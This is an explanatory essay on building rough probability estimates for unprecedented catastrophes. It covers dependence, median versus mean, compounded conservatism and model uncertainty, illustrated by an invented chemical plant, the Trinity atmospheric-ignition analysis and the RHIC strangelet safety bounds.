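# Rough probability estimates built from assumed inputs, and their use in decisions about catastrophic risk

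## How a rough risk estimate is built and what it may be asked to show

A rough risk estimate is a probability of a harmful event that an analyst calculates from a few assumed numbers because there is no record of past cases to count. Analysts use such estimates mostly for catastrophes that have never happened. They split the event into steps, assign a probability to each step and multiply the probabilities. The result is usually an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is meant to be right only to the nearest power of ten, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability of 1 in 5,000. People have made such estimates for the first atomic bomb test, nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle, laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, nuclear deterrence and, more recently, AI, and officials have based some decisions on them.

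### Why analysts multiply steps

For a familiar hazard, the probability comes from counting past cases. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), a critique of how American agencies assess cancer risks, contrasts road deaths with chemicals in the environment. The United States counts road deaths accurately, so two estimates of the lives that air bags would save seemed very far apart if they differed by a factor of two. Rival estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more.

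The fact that an event has never happened is only weak evidence about its probability. An event with a 3% chance each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of not happening in a century. A hundred years without the event is therefore some evidence that the annual probability is below about 3%, but it doesn't help in choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Engineers have faced this problem for decades. Garrick's *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU* describes how specialists in reactor safety and in nuclear weapons both have to put numbers on complex systems with very little experience of the events that matter most.

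Splitting the event into steps partly avoids the difficulty, since people may have seen some of the steps even if nobody has seen them all together. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace the usual framework to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The calculation is often a simple product. For pollutants, Resources' *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate* gives a product of six factors, including the quantity of the substance, the size of the population and the uptake.

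Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic gas beside a city. The gas kills people there only if a tank ruptures, the building around the tank then leaks, the scrubbers that should neutralise the gas fail, and the alarm also fails, so that nobody leaves in time. The plant is new and has no operating history. An analyst puts the chance of a rupture at 1 in 100 per year and the chance of each other failure at 1 in 100. Each of these is an assumed input, a number the analyst sets by judgement or analogy without measuring it for the case at hand. Multiplying the four gives a chance of 10^-8, or 1 in 100 million, per year that the gas kills people in the city. Over a century of operation, the chance is about 1 in a million.

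The multiplication is valid on one condition. Writing A, B, C and D for the four failures in order, the rule of probability is

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Each number has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the scrubbers and the alarm run on the same power supply. An alarm that fails once in a hundred tests may then fail almost every time the scrubbers do, which raises the product from 10^-8 to nearly 10^-6. Two factors are dependent when the value or occurrence of one changes the probability of the other, and the analyst then cannot simply multiply their separate probabilities. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence.

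### An estimate, a bound and an illustration

An analyst who gives a plant's risk as "1 in 100 million" may mean any of three things. "The probability is about 1 in 100 million" is an estimate, which is wrong if the true probability is far higher or far lower. "The probability is at most 1 in 100 million" is an upper bound, which the analyst argues the true probability does not exceed. It is wrong only if the true probability is higher, and it doesn't indicate how much lower the true probability may be. "If each step had a chance of 1 in 100, the result would be 1 in 100 million" is an illustrative estimate. It only calculates what follows from the assumed inputs, so no discovery about the plant could make it false.

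These claims support different decisions. If an upper bound is low enough and soundly argued, officials can conclude that the plant is acceptably safe, but a high upper bound does not show that it is dangerous. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that policy makers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually received only a "plausible upper bound" on a chemical's cancer risk, and that the agency's own assessment group admitted that the plausible lower bound was zero in most cases.

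An illustration can show what a person would have to believe to reach a given result, and it can support comparisons, but it cannot establish safety or danger. For example, a stronger tank that halves the chance of rupture halves the product of the four numbers, whatever the other three are. In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a dissertation in fire safety engineering, Abrahamsson (2002) argues that comparing similar designs for industrial plants is often much less sensitive to error than judging the absolute level of risk, because the same doubtful assumptions enter both sides. He adds that analysts need more care when the options differ in kind, such as sending dangerous goods by rail or by road.

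### The range around the product, and its mean

So far each input has been a single number, 1 in 100. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 is the analyst's median for each factor, meaning the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower, and that the analyst is 90% sure the true value lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Suppose also that the uncertainty about each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve. (A lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which no probability can have, but here they occur only about once in 2,000 draws, and cutting them off hardly changes the results below.) The four uncertainties are independent, so learning that one guess was too low would be no reason to revise the others.

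Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add when the quantities are summed. With four equally uncertain factors, the logarithm of the product therefore has a spread √4, or two, times as wide as that of one factor. Each factor had a 90% range of one power of ten either way, so the product has a 90% range of two powers of ten either way, from 10^-10 to 10^-6 around a median of 10^-8. This is narrower than the four powers of ten either way that would come from adding the factors' ranges, because an overestimate of one factor partly offsets an underestimate of another.

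The mean lies well above the median. For a lognormal quantity, the mean equals the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For one factor, σ is 1.40, which gives a mean of about 2.7 in 100. For the product, σ is 2.80, which gives a mean of about 5 × 10^-7, some 50 times the median. The range is symmetrical in powers of ten but not in ordinary numbers, where a hundredfold error upwards adds far more than a hundredfold error downwards takes away.

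| Figure for the invented plant | Probability per year | Share of the distribution below it | Deaths per year if a release kills one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the product | 10^-8 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Mean of the product | 5 × 10^-7 | 92% | 0.5 |
| 95th percentile of the product | 10^-6 | 95% | 1 |
| Every factor at its own 95th percentile | 10^-4 | 99.95% | 100 |

A decision that depends on how many deaths to expect, meaning the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number it would kill, should use the row for the mean. Nichols and Zeckhauser show why with two imaginary chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. Chemical B is 95% likely to be harmless and 5% likely to carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone who compares worst cases would choose A, while someone who goes by the most likely value would treat B as harmless. But once the uncertainty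 about B is taken into account, the chance of getting cancer from it is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. Aversion to risk doesn't affect the choice, because both chemicals lead to the same two outcomes, cancer or no cancer.

At the plant, the choice between median and mean could determine whether the authorities should buy a safeguard. Suppose they will pay $10 million to avert one expected death, and a safeguard that removes the danger entirely costs $1 million a year. The safeguard is worth $100,000 a year by the median and $5 million by the mean, so they should buy it only if they use the mean.

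For independent factors, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. If the analyst's four inputs had been means of 2.7 in 100 each, multiplying them would have given 5 × 10^-7, and widening the ranges around those means would not have changed the result. "We are very unsure of the inputs, so the true risk must be higher" is therefore a good objection to a figure built from medians, but not to one built from means, unless the factors depend on one another. So it matters a great deal whether an expert who said "about 1 in 100" meant a median or a mean. The US Office of Management and Budget, in a 2006 text that the National Academies quote, asked for "central or expected estimates" of a risk, as though either would do. For the plant, the two could differ by a factor of 50.

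The mean also has a weakness: it depends heavily on the part of the distribution the analyst knows least about. In the example, almost nine-tenths of the mean comes from the top 5% of the range. With no new evidence, an analyst could have reported a noticeably lower mean by choosing a curve with a thinner upper tail but the same median and 90% range for the product. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's method, scientists supply weights by judging how likely each rival risk estimate is to be correct. For a catastrophe without precedent, those weights are themselves assumed inputs.

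### Stacking conservative assumptions

An analyst who fears understating a danger may make conservative assumptions, which are inputs deliberately chosen to make the calculated risk too high. If the analyst sets all four factors at their 95th percentiles, 1 in 10 each, the product is 10^-4. Each factor's true value has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding its input, but the true product has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding 10^-4. To get the product's 95th percentile, the analyst would have to set each factor at about 1 in 32, near its 79th percentile.

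Risk analysts call this compounded conservatism. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, states that when independent inputs are all set at some upper percentile, their product falls at a higher one. The gap depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is relative to the others, and which percentile the analyst picked. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares two measures of the effect. The first is the ratio of the stacked figure to the value at the same percentile of the full distribution, which for the plant is 10^-4 over 10^-6, or 100. The second is the percentile at which the stacked figure falls in that distribution, here 99.95. She examined simple products and five published simulations, and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others. This variation is expected,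 since conservatism would not compound at all if three of the plant's four factors were known exactly.

Nichols and Zeckhauser calculate that if five independent factors are each set at only twice their expected value, the estimated risk is 32 times too high. Their examples come from the EPA, whose assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity and that some people spent their whole lives outdoors at the point of greatest pollution. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried only two values for each of three factors and got risks that differed by a factor of 35,000, and standard procedure would have used the conservative value for all three.

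Too much caution can also cause problems. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that it moved the EPA away from its own policy in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The agency had decided that no more than 5 to 10% of the exposed population should face a cancer risk above its goal, but it then issued guidance whose combined cautious assumptions led to clean-ups far stricter than that. In the British nuclear industry, the Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* describes over-conservatism as relatively common in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists excessive production costs among the symptoms.

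Uneven caution can also rank dangers in the wrong order. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, one twice as risky as the other. If assessors overstate the larger risk by a factor of two and the smaller by a factor of ten, the safer substance looks two and a half times as dangerous as the riskier one, and banning it may push people towards the riskier one.

Not everyone concluded that agencies should drop the practice. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, Finkel warned the EPA against hasty changes and wanted to keep the virtues of both prudence and good science. There is a mathematical reason to agree with him, at least in part. The 99.95% attached to the stacked figure holds only if the stated ranges are right, and people who guess at unfamiliar quantities often make their ranges too narrow. If an honest range for each factor had been a hundredfold either way instead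 of tenfold, the same 10^-4 would be only the 95th percentile of the product, which is an ordinary margin.

### When the doubts move together

Treating the four doubts as independent was also an assumption, and a generous one. The analyst's figures may all come from the same supplier's brochure, or all assume a competent maintenance crew. In that case, if one is too low, the others probably are too.

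In the extreme case, where the four factors are perfectly correlated, a high value of one is never offset by a low value of another. The product's 90% range therefore widens from two powers of ten either side of the median to four, running from 10^-12 to 10^-4, while the median stays at 10^-8. The figure from stacking, 10^-4, drops from the 99.95th percentile to the 95th, so it is no more conservative than each of its inputs. A moderate correlation is probably more realistic. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the range is a little over three powers of ten either way, and 10^-4 is at about the 98th percentile.

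The mean changes most, rising to roughly 1 in 1,000 per year under perfect dependence, even with each factor capped at 1. That is more than 2,000 times the mean under independence, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that every safeguard is almost useless. The product of the means no longer equals the mean of the product, so an analyst who had used means throughout would still have understated the risk. Abrahamsson warns that analysts short of data often assume independence because the method requires some assumption, and that they get distributions narrower than the evidence justifies.

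### Varying the inputs, and doubting the model

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs or the structure of a calculation to see how much the result, or the decision, changes. The simplest kind varies one input at a time. Moving the factor for the plant's alarm from the bottom of its range to the top, with the rest held at 1 in 100, raises the product from 10^-9 to 10^-7. Varying any other factor alone gives the same result. This method is quick and shows how much each input matters, but it misses the values near 10^-10 or 10^-6 that appear when several inputs are wrong at once.

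A joint analysis varies all the inputs at once, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results give a range for the product, which reflects any dependence between inputs that the analyst has specified.

The same runs can help rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the total uncertainty. Abrahamsson explains that this lets people spend research money where it will narrow the answer most. He adds that when inputs are correlated, a simple ranking can make one that has little effect look as important as the influential one it is correlated with. At the plant, all four inputs contribute equally, and learning one of them exactly would only shrink the range from a factor of 100 either way to a factor of about 54. If the alarm's range had been a hundredfold either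 way and the others tenfold, the alarm alone would account for more than half of the variance, and testing it would be the obvious first step. Whether this matters to the authorities depends on their decision threshold, the probability above which they would choose differently.

A Monte Carlo run covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of the inputs, assuming the calculation has the right form. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, which may omit pathways, rest on a wrong theory or wrongly assume independence. The EPA's cancer estimates contained both. The agency had to infer the effect of tiny doses from the effect of large ones. Its assessors used the steepest low-dose slope that the data could not rule out instead of the best-fitting one, which in most cases doubled or tripled the result, according to Nichols and Zeckhauser. The curve that the agency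 favoured, on which risk stays proportional to dose at low exposures, often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than other curves fitted to the same high-dose data. Theory did not clearly favour any of the curves, and no experiment could show which was most accurate.

Drawing more random values cannot reveal a route to disaster that the analyst left out. If a delivery lorry could crash and release the gas in the street, with a chance of 1 in a million per year, that omitted risk alone would be twice the calculated mean for the entire plant. Abrahamsson concludes that doubts about completeness are inherently hard to quantify. The whole argument may also contain a flaw, a possibility that physicists had to consider for bomb tests and particle colliders. Such gaps matter most for an upper bound, because a claim that the probability is "at most 10^-4" covers every route to the disaster,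 including those nobody thought of, whereas an illustration covers only the steps it lists.

### How much analysis a decision needs

Few decisions require all of this analysis. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. They are as follows, with Abrahamsson's account of them applied to the plant.

- Level 0 identifies the hazard and stops there. The gas could reach the city, and if a cheap fix exists, the owners should simply install it.
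- Level 1 takes the worst case without asking how likely it is: a million dead. Abrahamsson doubts that this often helps, since one can always imagine something still worse.
- Level 2 uses a plausible upper bound, such as the stacked 10^-4.
- Level 3 uses a best estimate or central value. This could be the median of 10^-8 or the mean of 5 × 10^-7, so an analyst working at this level has to say which.
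- Level 4 gives a full probability distribution of the outcomes, with chance and ignorance folded together.
- Level 5 keeps the two apart, and the result is a family of distributions in place of one.

Abrahamsson finds that level 2 is by far the most common in many branches of engineering. He considers interval analysis, which carries the lowest and highest value of each input through the calculation, the method best suited to it. A level 2 estimate works well for screening, since nobody needs to refine it if even the upper bound is tolerable. It works badly for deciding which risks to reduce on a limited budget because, as Paté-Cornell pointed out, ranking risks by their plausible upper bounds can give a different order from ranking them by their means.

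For an event that either happens or does not, a level 4 analysis combines chance and ignorance into a single probability. For the plant, this is the mean of 5 × 10^-7, which may be enough for a decision that the authorities must make today. A level 5 analyst would also report that the underlying probability might be anywhere from 10^-10 to 10^-6. Whether a sound tank ruptures in a given year is a matter of chance that further study will not change, but testing the scrubbers before the plant opens could reduce the ignorance about how good they are.

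## Bomb tests and particle colliders: could an experiment destroy the Earth?

The designers of the atomic bomb seem to have been the first to consider seriously whether an experiment could end life on Earth. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might ignite the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men decided they needed further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite.

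Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, was much less worried. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled checking in 1942 whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react. He found it "incredibly unlikely", and thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

### Comparing the energy gained with the energy lost

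Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in LA-602, a classified Los Alamos report written in 1946, the year after the first test. Bethe insisted that earlier calculations had settled the matter before the test.

The three physicists compared the rate at which heated air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy. A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses. To calculate the gain, they used the reaction they considered most important, in which two nitrogen nuclei form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei, assuming that any two that touched would react. In another version of the calculation, they made reactions rarer at low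 energies, because positively charged nuclei repel each other.

To calculate the loss, they traced how energy leaves the hot region. The nuclei pass some of it to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes without heating the neighbouring air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the conclusion that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature.

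The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". This factor fell as the temperature rose, but they argued that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach the temperatures at which it became uncomfortably small. In a very large fireball, collisions between electrons and radiation would also drain energy faster.

A safety factor doesn't give the probability of a disaster, which also depends on how accurate the calculation is. Suppose the calculated losses are ten times the gains. The air then ignites only if the calculation is wrong by more than a factor of ten in the dangerous direction. If there is a 5% chance of an error that large, there is a 5% chance of ignition. If there is instead a 5% chance of an error larger than a factor of two, and errors follow a lognormal distribution, the chance of ignition is about 1 in 40 million with the same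 safety factor. LA-602 contains no such judgement about its own accuracy, although it uses pessimistic inputs to make an error in the dangerous direction less likely.

Experiments later tested the most important of those inputs. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered. Teller and his colleagues had deliberately used a high estimate of how likely fusion was, and according to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that it was less likely than they had assumed.

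Measuring that input could not show whether the calculation had the right form. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) points out a caveat near the end of LA-602. The report concedes a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way than it had analysed, and calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

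### Compton's "three in a million"

The only probability in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, writing in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. She reported that Compton had resolved to stop the bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance had turned out slightly lower. The number is uncertain, because Kent and Philip Ball (in *Nautilus*) give it as three in a million, but Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

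Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure, since LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no result from which to derive one. In April 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe regarded the LA-602 analysis as definitive and thought it allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible process could produce the conditions for ignition. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

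In the 1970s, Bethe had blamed Buck, writing to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Ball is also suspicious of Buck's interview, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected a story that made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. Whichever account is right, the number may not have come from a calculation, and nothing in LA-602 suggests that it did.

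If Compton did hold this view, the figure is still useful as a measure of the highest risk he would accept. The world then had a little over two billion people, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton would have accepted that to build a weapon he feared Germany might build first.

Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction in the air or the sea "very well taken" and said that physicists needed to examine the question in detail. By the 1970s he was writing more bluntly that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" and "is simply impossible". If he was right, the physics justified the test without any estimate of probability. But the physics itself could have been wrong, and physicists faced the same doubt about particle colliders half a century later.

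### Five conditions for a runaway strangelet

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at very high energy. Newspapers and magazines asked whether it could destroy the planet. Two groups of physicists reviewed the possibilities. Brookhaven used the review by Busza and colleagues. Dar and colleagues also considered a later experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

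Both groups paid most attention to strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some physicists had suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it is called a strangelet. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, which are positively charged, and might absorb them and grow. Kent lists five conditions for this to end in disaster:

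1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Negatively charged strangelets can be stable, at least for some range of sizes.
3. The collisions at RHIC can produce negatively charged strangelets that last for some time.
4. Such a strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with nuclei into larger strangelets that are still negatively charged, in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth.

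Physicists generally accept the theoretical arguments against the existence and production of such strangelets. But Kent points out that if those arguments were wrong, a strangelet could also plausibly survive and grow. Giving each of the five conditions a small probability and multiplying them would therefore produce far too low a figure.

Both teams instead looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been hitting other nuclei for billions of years. If such collisions easily produced dangerous strangelets, astronomers should see the damage. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used the same approach in 1983 to assess a different fear, that a collider might make empty space decay into a more stable state.

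### What the Moon and the supernovae can rule out

Busza and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has survived for 4.5 billion years. Suppose that its history of cosmic-ray collisions is equivalent to R complete runs of the collider, and that each run has a small probability p of producing a killer strangelet. The expected number of killer strangelets on the Moon is then pR, and the chance that the Moon would have survived is

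P(Moon survives) = e^(−pR).

Under the most cautious assumptions in the team's revised paper, R is about 100,000. If p were 1 in 100, the Moon would have had essentially no chance of surviving, so its survival rules out a risk that high. The team's bound corresponds to a p of 1 in 100,000, the value at which the expected number of killer strangelets is one.

Kent noted in 2015 that this threshold is lenient. With an expected number of one, the Moon still had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk at the stated bound. To exclude only values of p that gave the Moon less than a 5% chance of survival, pR would have to be set at 3, which gives a bound of 3 in 100,000.

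The Moon could have survived even if RHIC were dangerous, because cosmic rays and colliders could produce strangelets at different speeds. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes matter at rest, so any strangelet it makes shoots forward at high speed and might break up before it slows down. RHIC's two beams collide head-on, which could leave a strangelet moving much more slowly. The strength of the bound therefore depends on assumptions about how collisions produce strangelets and about the strangelets' speed, stability and interactions with nuclei.

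Dar and colleagues dealt with the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space (summarised in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Galactic magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would absorb them and be destroyed by them. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode as supernovae, so they can put a limit on how often this happens, and therefore on how readily collisions produce dangerous strangelets.

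The table lists the bounds Kent reports and the expected number of deaths for each, assuming the true risk equals the bound and six billion people are alive.

| Basis of the bound | Probability of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year run | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions (Busza and colleagues) | below 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions (Busza and colleagues) | below 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
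| Moon, most cautious assumptions (Busza and colleagues) | below 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth (Dar and colleagues) | below 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Supernovae, destruction at some time in the next billion years (Dar and colleagues) | below 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |

The three bounds from the Moon rest on the same observation but differ by a factor of 500,000. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about a kind of matter that nobody has seen. Kent adds that neither team put a number on its confidence in those assumptions, and that the bounds are hard to interpret without one.

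### The reassurances that Busza's team withdrew

In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues gave bounds ten times higher than those in the table, the most cautious being 1 in 10,000. They nevertheless wrote that cosmic-ray collisions gave "ample reassurance", and that even their two weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". They also described the main bound from Dar and colleagues as 10^8 times lower than safety required. Kent points out that a bound 10^8 times higher would allow an expected two catastrophes in ten years, so the Earth could be likely to perish within about five.

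Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they inferred that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk works out to 2 × 10^-9 per year. A risk that high would give one expected catastrophe over 500 million years, or a 63% chance of at least one.

Kent guesses that Busza's team, though capable physicists, made such claims because a tiny number seemed to leave room for any amount of caution. On the figures in their first version, if a run of the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be around e^(−10,000). This chance is very sensitive to the probability of disaster, which is inside the exponent. Reducing that probability from near certainty to 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected number of strangelets from 10,000 to one and raises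 the Moon's chance of surviving to 37%.

After Kent's criticism, Busza's team removed the reassuring descriptions and said they were not trying to decide what upper limit would be acceptable. They stressed that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient without the bounds. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible, but says the public had heard a different argument. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version. He knew of no attempt to get a new authorisation, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original paper.

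### Is a bound of 2 × 10^-8 low enough?

Kent starts from the fact that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The true risk could be exactly zero, and Kent says it is zero if current theory is right.

He then proposes that anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the true risk was equal to the bound. If they would not, the case for safety needs support beyond the bound itself.

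To apply the test, Kent multiplies the probability by the number of people who would die. With six billion people, a probability of 2 × 10^-8 gives 120 expected deaths. For one person, that probability is a tiny risk, which Kent compares to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But the collider would impose the risk on everyone at once, for the sake of one experiment.

Kent argues that a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing all six billion people on Earth is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He bases this on two usual principles of risk analysis. The first is that people are generally averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers profit on average. The second is the usual assumption that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. Kent thinks it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain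 to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths or fewer. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". Kent thought this remark a good reason not to rely on physicists' expertise in risk.

He also compares the bound with existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. A serious accident at such a site might typically kill about five people. To be consistent with this policy, the annual risk of killing everyone would have to be well below 10^-15, which is roughly one in a million times five deaths, divided by six billion people. Dar's main bound is about two million times higher than that. Kent also estimates that the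 Earth could support another 10^17 lives over the next billion years. Counting those lives would lower the acceptable risk to about 10^-22 per year.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The claim that the bounds alone were insufficient depends only on the judgement that 120 certain deaths would be too many, which few people would dispute. The figure of 10^-15 comes from applying a target meant for accidents that kill a handful of people to a disaster a billion times larger, and the figure of 10^-22 also depends on a guess about the next billion years. Someone could reject both figures and still agree that Busza's team had to withdraw its reassurances.

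### Objections to Kent's standard

One objection Kent discusses is that he counts the harm a risk could do and ignores the benefits of taking it. He answers that the comparison with 120 deaths already includes the benefits, since people would refuse to run a collider that was certain to kill 120 people even though they knew it would advance physics. He concedes that the objection is stronger against the limit of 10^-15, because research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that chance could well exceed 10^-15. But benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking, and the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible.

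Another objection is that nobody could live by such a strict standard, because it would prohibit much more than colliders. Kent wants specific examples before he accepts this. He thinks Brookhaven could almost certainly have lowered its bounds substantially through more theoretical work, perhaps along with a cautious series of preliminary experiments. He admits that this might delay or prevent some interesting research. Others object that people happily accept some danger for other things they value. Kent replies that policymakers count lives because nearly everyone agrees that lives matter, and that no other measure has comparable support.

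Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks we already face. Astronomers put the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth at about 10^-8 per year. Such an impact might cause human extinction, so Kent takes the natural risk to be between 10^-9 and 10^-8 per year. He doesn't see why one danger should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. If an industry killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, nobody would excuse it on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes. Humanity may also be able to deflect asteroids.

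Some of the bounds would fail the test anyway. Kent gives the limit for the test as 10^-9 per year, the bottom of the range for asteroids. Dar's main bound, 2 × 10^-9 per year, is lower than most of that range but twice the limit. The most cautious bound from the Moon, 10^-6 per year, is at least a hundred times too high.

The strongest case for RHIC probably combines the bounds with the theory, as Kent suggests. Suppose physicists are 99.9% sure that dangerous strangelets cannot exist. The bound then matters only in the remaining 0.1% of cases, so 120 expected deaths become at most 0.12. Kent had heard such arguments in conversation but knew of none in print, and he warned that they need care because the two parts are not independent. The bounds rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave, so if the theory is wrong about whether dangerous strangelets can exist, it may also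 be wrong about what the Moon's survival shows.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Kent mostly asked whether the bounds were low enough if they were valid. Ord and colleagues ask how much confidence anyone should have that such an argument is valid at all. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

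P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

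Both added numbers are assumed, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion. If it were one in 10, the total would be about one in 10,000. The estimate is therefore only illustrative, but it shows that a reader should not simply adopt the report's figure of one in a billion.

A critic could object that a mistake might just as well have made the report's figure too high. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but point out that when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, the adjustment hardly matters for an ordinary risk of 10%. A critic could also object that, by this argument, no action would be allowed, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism,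 *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out.

They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the probability in the example is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in ten million. This is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

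To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to the case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation works out the answer. They think the usual distinction between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty is too crude here, because it leaves out plain mistakes in calculation and failures of the background theory. The probability that all three parts are good enough is

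P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. The model's probability is conditional on the theory because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be adequate. Arithmetic doesn't depend on either.

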